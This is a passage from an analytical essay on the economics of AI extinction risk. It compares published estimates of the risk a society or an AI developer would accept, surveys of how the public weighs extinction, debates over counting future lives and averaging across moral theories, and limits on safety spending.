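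The result changes if AI also makes people live longer. According to Jones, even people with a risk aversion of 3 would accept an extinction risk of about 25% if AI halved death rates. Suppose people die at a rate of 1% a year and discount the future by another 1% a year. Halving the death rate lowers the combined rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes remaining life worth a third more. A 25% risk of extinction exactly cancels that gain. A selfish person should care only about the total risk of dying, because dying of cancer is as bad for them as being killed by AI.

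In Stanford GSB Insights' *At What Point Do We Decide AI’s Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* (2024), Jones cautions that his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions.

### A planner who accepts 0.28%

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) find a much lower acceptable risk. They imagine a benevolent planner who can keep economic growth at 1.75% a year or let AI take over the economy's main decisions. A takeover would kill everyone at once with some probability, and otherwise raise growth to 30% a year. The planner discounts the future at 3% a year.

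The planner accepts a one-off extinction risk of at most 45% with log utility, 0.28% with a risk aversion of 1.5, and about 0.001% with a risk aversion of 2. (One sentence in the paper gives the second figure as 0.0028%, but the table gives 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner with log utility would accept AI only if humanity had at least 42 years left. With a risk aversion of 1.5, the minimum would be 196 years.

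Curvature only partly explains a limit as low as 0.28%. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to survive, and set satisfaction at that minimum to zero. Their results match a starting consumption of about 47,000 times the minimum. At that level, with a risk aversion of 1.5, people already have 99.5% of the greatest possible satisfaction, so even explosive growth can add almost nothing.

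This assumption also values one year of life at about 430 years of consumption, which is extraordinarily high. Jones's $10 million for a person's whole remaining life equals only about 180 years of consumption. If a year of life were worth six years of consumption, as in the example above, the same planner would accept a risk of about 16%. The 0.28% figure is therefore far too low for anyone who accepts the usual VSL. Growiec and Prettner advise caution about their results because few economists have applied this kind of utility function to extinction.

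The table compares the main results.

| Study and assumptions | Benefit of success | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, launch now or never | Longer life | 97% |
| Bostrom, launch now or never, 3% discounting | Longer life | 44% |
| Bostrom, risk falls 10% a year | Longer life | 19% |
| Growiec and Prettner, log utility | Faster growth | 45% |
| Jones, log utility | Faster growth | 33% |
| Jones, risk aversion of 3 | Faster growth and half the death rate | 25% |
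| Jones, risk aversion of 2 or 3 | Faster growth | 2% or less |
| Growiec and Prettner, risk aversion of 1.5 | Faster growth | 0.28% |
| Growiec and Prettner, risk aversion of 2 | Faster growth | 0.001% |

The highest estimates of acceptable risk come from studies in which people risk their remaining years of life to gain more years. When the benefit is only money, the acceptable risk depends on whether there is a limit to how much satisfaction money can bring, and how close people already are to it. The option to wait also lowers the acceptable risk, because AI could be launched more safely later.

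At a 5% risk of extinction, people with log utility should go ahead with AI. The more risk-averse people in Jones's model should refuse unless they expect AI to lengthen their lives. In Bostrom's basic model, it is best to launch immediately at 5% if the risk is falling by 10% a year, but to wait about seven months if it is falling by 50% a year.

Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will make the real decision, and that these people are unusually willing to take risks. A leader with log utility would accept a 45% risk of extinction, while the planner with a risk aversion of 1.5 would accept no more than 0.28%. Such a leader could care about everyone equally and still take a risk that most people would reject.

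### Benefits that developers do not keep

The benefits of AI are partly an externality too. If a company's system cures a disease, most of the gain goes to patients. The benefit multiplier is the total gain from success divided by the developer's own gain.

In Bostrom's basic model, the benefit multiplier is about equal to the loss multiplier. A developer's 5,000 staff would live longer, like everyone else, if the launch succeeded, and would die with everyone else if it failed. As in the earlier model of waiting, the number of other people cancels out, so staff who cared only about their own survival would accept roughly the same 97% risk as the average person. The risk acceptable to the developer differs from the risk acceptable to society when success brings the developer something extra, such as profit or fame, or when later generations count.

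Companies usually keep only a small part of the gains from new technology. In a 2004 paper, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the total gains from their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Competitors copied the innovations and prices fell, so consumers got most of the rest. The total gains were therefore about 45 times what innovators kept, which is a benefit multiplier of about 45.

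The loss multiplier on present deaths is far larger, at about 59,000 for a company worth $1.4 trillion. If society's acceptable risk is 2% and its loss would be $82 quadrillion, the total gain from success must be about $1.7 quadrillion. The company's shareholders would get 2.2% of that gain, or $37 trillion, and would lose $1.4 trillion in an extinction. If they considered only the money, their acceptable risk would be 37 ÷ (37 + 1.4), or about 96%. It would still be about 84% if each life were valued at $2 million.

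If AI posed no danger, a benefit multiplier of 45 would make companies invest too little in it, because they would reject projects that cost more than their small share of the gains. The usual remedy would be a subsidy. But this tendency to underinvest does not offset companies' neglect of the risk of extinction. The two errors would cancel only if a company kept just 1/59,000 of the gains, or about 0.002%.

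Nordhaus's estimate is an average for past innovations, and AI companies may keep a larger or smaller share of the gains. If one company had no close rivals and kept 20%, the benefit multiplier would fall to 5, and the company would be even more willing to gamble. Strong competition would reduce its share but could also make it hurry.

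## How the public compares near-extinction with extinction

Published estimates of the future-to-present ratio run from about zero to 10^48. Surveys of the public can help to choose among them only if social loss is defined by what living people value. How much those people care about later generations then determines the ratio. This definition fits economists' usual practice of measuring a loss by what people would give up to avoid it, as with the value of a statistical life (VSL).

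If an ethical theory such as the total view or a person-affecting view defines the social loss, survey results do not affect it. A survey-based definition is awkward because later generations cannot answer the survey. They count only as far as today's respondents care about them, so if the public were selfish, the future would be worthless by definition.

Growiec and Prettner write that extinction should intuitively be a greater loss than all the deaths combined, because it would also end human history and heritage. Parfit shared that intuition but expected most people to disagree.

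### The 2019 experiments

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. Their abstract reports 2,507 participants from the British public, the American public and British students, but the samples described in the text add up to 2,485.

In an initial survey of 183 Americans, 78% said human extinction would be bad. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents averaged 6.0 for how strongly they felt humanity needs to prevent it. They were close to neutral, at 4.5, on whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, the claim the total view depends on.

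The main experiment used three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Schubert and colleagues lowered Parfit's 99% to 80% to make humanity's recovery more plausible. They also replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace has pleasant associations that might affect the answers.

Participants ranked the outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then judged which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% and 100% dead. The study counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

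Each participant saw one of five versions:

- The control version gave only the three outcomes.
- The animal version replaced people with zebras, whose extinction would have little effect on humans.
- The sterilization version left everyone alive but made 80% or 100% of people unable to have children.
- The long-term version reminded people that survivors could recover and go on to a long future, while extinction would leave no future.
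- The "utopia" version promised a very long future without war, crime or sadness, both with no catastrophe and after a recovery from the 80% catastrophe.

The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad. The last column covers 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Schubert and colleagues recruited them through social media groups on the subject and the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good.

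| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% (50 of 213) | 19% (27 of 144) | 37% (24 of 65) | 86% (24 of 28) |
| Zebras | 44% (98 of 221) | 35% (55 of 159) | – | – |
| Sterilization | 47% (97 of 208) | 29% (44 of 153) | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% (97 of 193) | 39% (58 of 147) | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% (165 of 215) | 67% (105 of 157) | 77% (63 of 82) | 95% (35 of 37) |

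Parfit was right about most people. The British result also held in the American and Oxford samples, except that the sterilization version did not differ significantly from the control in the American sample (P = 0.059).

These percentages leave out everyone who gave a different ranking, including 17% of the British control group and 34% of the Oxford one. Of all 257 people in the British control group, 19% found extinction uniquely bad.

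Schubert and colleagues conclude that people attend mainly to the immediate victims. A catastrophe that kills 80% of people causes four times as many deaths as then losing the remaining 20%, so anyone comparing death tolls will find the first loss larger. In scenarios where nobody dies, or where the victims are zebras, more people notice what is special about losing the whole species.

But this explains only part of the pattern. Nobody dies in the sterilization version, yet 53% of the British respondents and 71% of the Americans still thought the step to 80% was larger. They may have given more weight to the disappointment of people who would want children and could not have them than to the end of humanity.

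### What the answers imply for the ratio

The answers give a rough limit on the future-to-present ratio, F/N, where N is present people's loss and F is the value of the lost future. Suppose every death counts equally and the survivors are certain to rebuild. The 80% catastrophe is then a loss of 0.8N, and killing the survivors as well adds a loss of 0.2N + F. The second loss is larger only if F is more than 0.6N.

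On these assumptions, the people who find extinction uniquely bad are those with a ratio above 0.6. About three-quarters of the British control group were below 0.6. For a developer with 5,000 staff, a ratio of 0.6 raises the multiplier from 1.64 million to only 2.6 million. In the utopia version, most people were above 0.6, but the question sets no upper limit, so their answers are as consistent with a ratio of 1 as with 25,000.

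Doubts about recovery weaken this inference, as they weaken Parfit's claim. If r is again the chance that the survivors rebuild, the 80% catastrophe costs 0.8N + (1 − r)F, and the further step to extinction costs 0.2N + rF. The further step is larger only if

(2r − 1) × F > 0.6N

At a 75% chance of recovery, the ratio would have to be above 1.2. At 50% or less, no future is valuable enough to make the second step larger. A person who cares enormously about later generations but expects the survivors to die out should therefore answer that the first step is larger.

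The control version does not mention recovery, the long-term version raises it as a possibility, and the utopia version makes it certain. So some of the rise across the versions may come from new beliefs about whether the survivors would recover rather than from greater concern for the future.

### Reflection or suggestion

Schubert and colleagues suggest that more people might find extinction uniquely bad if they thought about it more carefully. The Psychologist similarly described people in the study as going beyond a gut feeling once they had to reflect on the long term.

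The best evidence for this reading is from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In both the British and American samples, people with higher scores were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The effect was probably small. The paper reports an odds ratio of 1.2 for the Americans and 1.6 for the British, but the coefficient printed beside the British figure implies about 1.16. An odds ratio of 1.16 or 1.2 would raise a share of 23% to about 26%.

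Alternatively, the added text may have steered people toward an answer. The long-term reminder prompted participants to consider what humanity would lose in the future, but nothing similar reminded them of the suffering of billions of victims. In the utopia version, two of the three outcomes end in paradise, and the third ends with the permanent loss of all human knowledge and culture. Participants could easily guess which answer the researchers had in mind. A fairer test would give people arguments of equal length on both sides, or more time.

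The utopia version also makes the future at stake much better, so people can reasonably switch answers without changing their values. The first group of Americans expected a future only about as good as the present, so the 67% and 77% figures concern a world that most people do not expect. The long-term version is a better guide to how people judge the future they do expect, if the reminder did not bias them too much. In that version, the British were evenly divided and most Americans were still unconvinced.

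People focused on existential risk gave the same answer with or without a description of the future. Their consistency shows that the question measures a real difference in outlook, but it doesn't explain the difference. They may have started focusing on existential risk because they already held this view, or they may have learned it from one another.

Self-selected groups can differ greatly from other groups on related questions too. Before a public event at Harvard, the median attendee put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI at about 50%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI researchers answering a similar question gave a median answer of 5%.

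### Extinction compared with other aims

A later set of surveys asked how much priority preventing extinction should get, and also whether extinction would be good or bad. For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,147 people in four American samples and one Chinese sample between 2022 and 2024. In the three samples that answered the question about whether extinction would be good or bad, 66% to 70% said that extinction within about a century would be bad, 7% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither.

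The reasons respondents endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. The first two concern more than the immediate victims, so people care about the future to some degree, even if this concern rarely determines how they compare extinction with near-extinction.

How much Americans care about preventing extinction seems to depend on how they are asked. Of 185 Americans, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". When another 251 Americans ranked eight aims, it came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes. The ranking is the better evidence, because people can agree with a statement about one aim without weighing it against others.

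In the first group, 92% thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, so hopelessness does not explain the low rank. People also do not consider extinction very unlikely. The median estimate of its probability this century was 5% in the two American surveys and 15% in the Chinese one. But the median American said the probability would have to be 30% before preventing extinction became the top priority, and the median Chinese respondent said 40%.

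Those thresholds are hard to reconcile with counting lives equally. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, one group first said how likely the destruction of a city of a million people would have to be to become society's top priority, then answered the same question for the whole world. Thinking about the city first lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%.

The world has 8,200 times as many people as the city. If priority depended only on expected deaths, the world's threshold would be 1/8,200 of the city's. The city's threshold cannot exceed 100%, so the world's could be at most about 0.012%, even if future lives were given no weight. The median of 9.5% is nearly 800 times that.

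Lowering the threshold did not significantly change people's priorities. On a scale from −3 (strongly favor current problems such as health care and education) to +3 (strongly favor preventing extinction), the group that had considered the city averaged 0.64 and the other group averaged 0.54.

Coleman and colleagues studied another 568 Americans and gave some of them a 10- to 15-minute lesson on multiplying an event's probability by the size of its consequences. Most of those who took the lesson learned the method, but their priorities were almost identical to those of people who had no lesson (−0.69 and −0.68). The lesson did lower their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.

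People's priorities may be less fixed than these two experiments suggest. Without any intervention, people in the first slightly favored preventing extinction (averaging 0.54), while people in the second slightly favored current problems (averaging −0.68 on the same scale). The surveys were only two months apart. One possible cause of the difference is the order of the questions, since the first survey began with a scenario in which everyone dies and the second began by asking how likely extinction is.

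### What people say they would pay

Coleman and colleagues also asked the first group of Americans what share of the world's income should go toward reducing extinction risk. The median answer was 11%, or about $1,500 a year for every person alive. They thought the world was spending 2%. The 11% is between the 8.1% average in Jones's simulations and the 15.8% in his main case, although his figures are shares of American output and cover only the risk from AI.

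The 11% figure cannot be used to put a value on extinction, because respondents were not told how much safety the money would buy. They also did not have to pay the money themselves or say what governments should cut to fund it.

Surveys about AI have the same limitation. In early 2024, Noetel, Saeri and Graham reported that most of a nationally representative sample of Australians thought preventing catastrophic AI risks should rank alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war (*80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority*, 2024). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that a majority did not support developing human-level AI until it is proven safe and controllable (*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, 2025).

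*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Flying kills about 150 people a year (University of Queensland, *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap*, 2026). An extinction risk of about 1 in 55 million per year would cause the same number of deaths on average. AI researchers' median estimate of 5%, spread over a century, is about 27,000 times higher. But the respondents have not said what they would give up for airline-level safety, such as earlier cures or cheaper services.

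A better survey would ask people how much they would pay for a small cut in the risk of extinction, and how much for an equal cut in the risk of a disaster that kills 99% of people but is certain to end in recovery. If they would pay three times as much for the first, their future-to-present ratio would be about 2. Even then, people often promise money easily when nobody will collect it, and their answers may change as they learn more. Melamed, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Popular Impact*, surveyed 2,997 Americans and Britons about defending the Earth from asteroids. By the end, respondents were allocating an average of 3 percent more to asteroid defense.

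### What governments actually spend

Asteroid defense has strong public support in the United States but little government funding. In *Existential AI risk*, a response to Jones, Chevalier (2025) cites a 2023 poll in which 60% of American adults wanted asteroid defense to be NASA's highest priority and only 9% thought NASA should not do it. The United States spent about $300 million on it in 2025, less than a dollar per person.

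Chevalier works out what value per life would justify the spending since 2015. She puts the yearly chance of an asteroid strike fatal to all or a substantial part of the United States at 2.4 in a million, and guesses that NASA's work has halved it. Over ten years, that removes a risk of 12 in a million for each of 340 million Americans and saves about 4,100 lives on average. At a generous total cost of $3 billion, the spending is justified if a life is worth at least about $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million she uses as a benchmark.

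Her estimate is probably too low, because it treats an asteroid big enough to destroy one city as if it would kill everyone in the country. Counting only asteroids that could end civilization, which have a 1 in 700,000 chance of striking each year, raises the implied value of a life to about $1.2 million, still far below the benchmark. If Americans cared equally about everyone on Earth, the same spending would imply about $51,000 per life.

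At $0.75 million per life, the multiplier for a $1.4 trillion company would fall from 59,000 to about 4,400. Chevalier gives two possible explanations for the low spending. People may think extinction is a smaller loss than the sum of the individual deaths, or they may care a great deal about extinction but misjudge small probabilities, so they put little pressure on politicians.

The surveys fit the second explanation better. Most people call extinction bad and want more spending to prevent it. Hardly anyone would consider everyone dying at once less bad than the same people dying one at a time. Government budgets also reflect lobbying, habit and the hope that other countries will pay, so they are a poor measure of how much citizens think they would lose.

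## How far each assumption moves the multiplier

The multiplier is the product of two factors, so one table can show every combination of the main estimates. The rows vary by private loss and the columns by future-to-present ratio. Multiplying powers of ten means adding their exponents, so 10^4.8 × 10^4.4 = 10^9.2. Adding 1 to an exponent makes the number ten times as large, and adding 0.3 roughly doubles it.

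| Private loss | Unit | Present deaths only (× 10^0) | Short expected future (× 10^1.1) | Long expected future (× 10^4.4) | Highest published count (× 10^48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All investors' wealth ($500 trillion) | Dollars | 10^2.2 | 10^3.3 | 10^6.6 | 10^50.2 |
| Company value ($1.4 trillion) | Dollars | 10^4.8 | 10^5.9 | 10^9.2 | 10^52.8 |
| Staff's lives (5,000) | Lives | 10^6.2 | 10^7.3 | 10^10.6 | 10^54.2 |
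| One executive's life | Lives | 10^9.9 | 10^11.0 | 10^14.3 | 10^57.9 |

The dollar rows value each life at $10 million. The short future assumes a one-in-six risk of extinction every century, which gives a future-to-present ratio of 12. The long future assumes another million years at today's population, which gives a ratio of about 25,000. The last column uses Bostrom's count of possible digital lives. Giving that future a one-in-a-trillion chance lowers each exponent in the column by 12.

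The smallest multiplier in the table is about 160 and the largest is about 10^58.

### The disagreements, from largest to smallest

Counting future people changes the multiplier by 1.1 to 48 powers of ten, depending on how many of them there would be. No observation can show whether a life that never begins is a loss, so only argument could settle whether to count them, unless the social loss is defined by what living people value, in which case a survey could settle it.

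The arguments have not produced agreement, and there is reason to doubt that they will. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, cite proofs that any theory avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion has some other implication most people dislike, such as that adding people with miserable lives can be better than adding people with good ones. To settle the question, someone would have to show convincingly which of these implications is acceptable. Greaves and Ord think an honest inquirer should stay uncertain for now.

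For people who count future lives, the multiplier also depends on how long humanity will last. Assuming the long future instead of the short one adds 3.3 powers of ten, and the highest count adds almost 44 more. Evidence can help narrow this range, but survival alone is weak evidence. If the risk were one in six per century, humanity would still have an 83% chance of surviving the next century, so we would learn little about whether the true risk is high or low if it did. The chance of surviving would fall to 1 in 100 only after about 25 centuries at that risk.

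Records of near-misses, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, are more informative than survival alone, and proof that some danger had ended for good would be too. A space settlement that could survive without the Earth would be evidence for the larger counts. Whether to count digital minds is harder to settle, because people might still disagree about whether a machine was conscious even after it existed.

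The choice of private stake moves the multiplier by up to 7.7 powers of ten, from all investors' wealth to one executive's life. Switching from the company's value to its staff's lives moves it by only 1.4 powers of ten. The choice is partly a matter of definition, because the right stake depends on the question. A regulator setting a fine needs the company's finances, while anyone asking whether fear of death restrains an executive needs the value of that executive's life, shown in the bottom row.

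Companies' behavior could show which stake drives their decisions. If they delayed releases when their legal liability rose, but not when their staff became more afraid of extinction, that would be good evidence that money matters more to them.

Tan found that a larger shared loss does not necessarily slow a race, so even a correct estimate of the private stake would not predict how fast companies move. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that compete for commercial leadership and share the risk of catastrophe. In an illustrative calibration, the most dangerous period of AI development lasts 18 months when the labs race and 69 months under a common limit on research. Gan attributes 65% of the extra catastrophe risk from racing to the contest itself if the risk at full speed is 75%, and 44% if the risk at full speed is 25%.

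The value of a statistical life (VSL) matters least, and only in the dollar rows. Shulman and Thornley give the US Department of Transportation's range as about $7 million to $16.5 million, which spans 0.4 powers of ten. Adjusting for the world's lower incomes reduces the multiplier by 0.4 to 0.8 powers of ten. More wage studies and surveys in poor countries could narrow this range, but whether a poor person's death should count for less is an ethical question.

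Using Posner's value of $50,000 per life would cut the multiplier by a factor of about 200. That value is too low to use here because it implies that all the world's people are worth $410 trillion, less than the $500 trillion they own.

### Why an average is treacherous

Someone unsure which estimate is right might average them, weighting each by their credence in it, which is how likely they think it is to be true. Suppose they give 99% credence to a multiplier of 59,000 and 1% to a multiplier of 10^20. The average is

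0.99 × 59,000 + 0.01 × 10^20 ≈ 10^18

The estimate of 59,000 has almost all the credence but contributes less than one part in ten trillion of the average. Replacing it with 100 or a billion would leave the average at 10^18. Lowering the credence in the high estimate from 1% to one in a million would reduce the average only to 10^14. The average is effectively the high estimate multiplied by its probability, so the work on company accounts and the value of life has no visible effect on it.

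Averaging the exponents instead gives about 84,000. This is not the expected loss, so using it to guide decisions needs some other justification, even though it looks more sensible.

The average also depends on which loss is held constant across the rival views. The sum above holds the developer's loss constant and lets the social loss vary, which gives a multiplier of 10^18. If the social loss is constant instead, and the developer's share of it is either 1/59,000 or 1/10^20, the same credences give an average share of about 1/60,000, or a multiplier of about 60,000.

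Choosing between these results requires a common scale for different moral theories. Greaves and Ord compare a population of 4 people with an average wellbeing of 50 and a population of 16 people with an average of 25. The larger population is better by 200 units on the total view and worse by 25 on the average view, so equal credence in the two views seems to favor the larger population. But if one unit on the average view counted as much as a million on the total view, equal credence would favor the smaller population. Neither view includes a rate for converting between the two units.

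The total view and a person-affecting view have a more natural common scale, because both can give the same value to a year of life for someone alive today. On that scale, the average is 10^18. Another approach sets the scale so that theories with equal credence have equal influence, which makes it much harder for one theory to dominate. Choosing a common scale isn't a problem when the 1% is the chance of an event, such as people settling the galaxy, because all the outcomes can then be compared under a single moral theory.

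### The case for accepting the average

People routinely act on possibilities they think unlikely. Greaves and Ord compare acting on a small credence in the total view to having home insurance, which people sensibly buy even though the chance of a claim may be well below 1%. Someone who instead acts only on the theory they find most likely could choose an option they are 90% sure is much worse, because if they spread their credence over many theories, they might have only 10% in their favorite.

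Greaves and Ord consider a case with a million-year future and 7 billion people per century, each living 100 years, so 70 trillion future lives are at stake. Everyone now alive can give up 0.1% of their lifetime wellbeing to reduce the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000.

- The sacrifice costs present people the equivalent of 7 million lives.
- It saves 700 million future lives on average.
- The total view therefore favors it by 693 million lives, and a person-affecting view opposes it by 7 million.

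The first number is 99 times the second, so the sacrifice is better on average if credence in the total view is more than about 1% of credence in the person-affecting view. The model leaves out present people's deaths in an extinction, but counting them would add only about 70,000 to the average number of lives saved. In a second case, where humanity could settle 100,000 planets, a credence of about one in 100 million in the total view is enough.

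Refusing to pursue small chances of huge outcomes also has strange consequences. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for a slightly smaller chance of 100 years, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, but after 50,000 trades the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of living past that night.

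To avoid this outcome, the person must either turn down a vastly larger prize at some point because it carries a tiny extra risk, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

One way to justify stopping is to put a limit on how valuable any outcome can be. The value of saving future people then depends on how close the world already is to that limit. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) objects that such theories make today's choices depend on events nobody can affect, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

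### The case for refusing it

Wilkinson also gives the example that makes many people reject ordinary averaging. A donor can either spend $2,000 on bed nets and save one life for certain, or fund research with a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Ordinary averaging favors the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100, and would still favor it if the bed nets saved a billion lives. Philosophers call this fanaticism. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) defines it to cover losses too, so that for any bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse.

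Wilkinson replies that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. This is a good reason to distrust a quick reaction to a probability of 1 in 10^100, but it doesn't show that the opposite answer is right.

Averaging also lets the most extreme theory a person considers determine the result. Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who uses expected utility to handle uncertainty about values, and has any credence in a fanatical theory, must become fanatical. Greaves and Ord accept that this can be absurd, since a minuscule credence that it is very good to set cats on fire for fun should not determine what anyone does.

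The average can even change sign. On critical-level views, an extra life makes the world better only if its wellbeing is above some threshold. Suppose someone gives 40% credence to the total view, which has a threshold of zero, and 10% to a view with a threshold of 50. Weighted by credence, these two views together act like a single view with a threshold of 10. If future people have an average wellbeing of 8, each of them counts as a loss on average, and a large enough future makes extinction look like an enormous gain. Greaves and Ord expect future lives to be above any plausible averaged threshold, but the sign of the average depends on that expectation.

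The philosopher Christian Tarsney thinks it may be permissible either to act on tiny chances of enormous value or to ignore them, according to a summary of his paper. Two people with the same evidence could then reasonably choose differently.

Greaves and Ord's insurance comparison is convincing for the long expected future. The total view has serious defenders, so a credence of 1% or more is reasonable, and a million years is within the range that ordinary evidence about species supports. The comparison is much weaker for the highest counts, which combine the total view with speculation about digital minds and the settlement of the whole reachable universe.

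### The ceiling on payment

A society cannot spend more than it has, so beyond some point a larger multiplier still means a larger loss but no longer changes how much the society should pay for safety.

Suppose a safeguard would remove a 1% risk of extinction. The table shows the most it would be worth to the shareholders of a $1.4 trillion company and to the world, using the worldwide figure of $2 million per life. The last column shows the equivalent amounts for a one-in-a-million risk.

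| Losses counted | Worth of removing a 1% risk | Worth of removing a one-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders' money | $14 billion | $1.4 million |
| Present deaths | $164 trillion | $16 billion |
| Present deaths and a short future | $2.1 quadrillion | $213 billion |
| Present deaths and a long future | $4.1 quintillion | $410 trillion |

Even shareholders who care only about money should want the safeguard if it costs $1 billion, but they should refuse it at $100 billion. At that price it is still a bargain for the world, whether or not future people count.

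The dispute about future people affects the answer only if the safeguard costs more than $164 trillion, or about 17 months of world output. The world's households own about $500 trillion, so they could not pay $2.1 quadrillion, let alone $4.1 quintillion. The practical limit is below $500 trillion, because people need to eat and housing wealth cannot all be converted into safety research.

In general, the multiplier stops affecting payment at

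**Ceiling = what society can spend ÷ (risk removed × private loss)**

With $500 trillion to spend, a 1% risk and a company worth $1.4 trillion, the ceiling on the multiplier is about 36,000. If the risk is one in a million, the ceiling rises to about 360 million, so future people matter much more to the decision. A $100 billion program that removed this smaller risk would cost too much if we counted only present people, but it would be worth buying if we also counted even the short future.

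Returns to safety spending also fall well before the money runs out. In Jones's main case, giving modest weight to future generations raises the best share of output to spend on safety from 15.8% to 29.5%. The last two rows of the table below apply his equation to larger ratios, with his other inputs unchanged.

| Future-to-present ratio | Best share of yearly output for ten years | Risk left, from 1% |
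|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| 2 | 29.5% | 0.56% |
| 12 | 45% | 0.52% |
| 25,000 | 93% | 0.50% |

Raising the ratio from 12 to 25,000 doubles the spending but removes only another 0.02 percentage points of risk, because Jones assumes money can never remove more than half the risk. Counting the cost in all ten years instead of just one lowers the shares to about 0%, 5%, 21% and 84%, but spending still rises far more slowly than the loss.

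The ceiling applies only to spending on safety. A society at that ceiling can still decide not to build the system, because giving up the benefits people would have had requires no money. In Bostrom's basic model of longer lives, raising the future-to-present ratio from 12 to 25,000 lowers the acceptable risk from 72% to about 0.14%. A society that can spend no more on safety could therefore still have to settle how much the future counts before deciding whether to go ahead.
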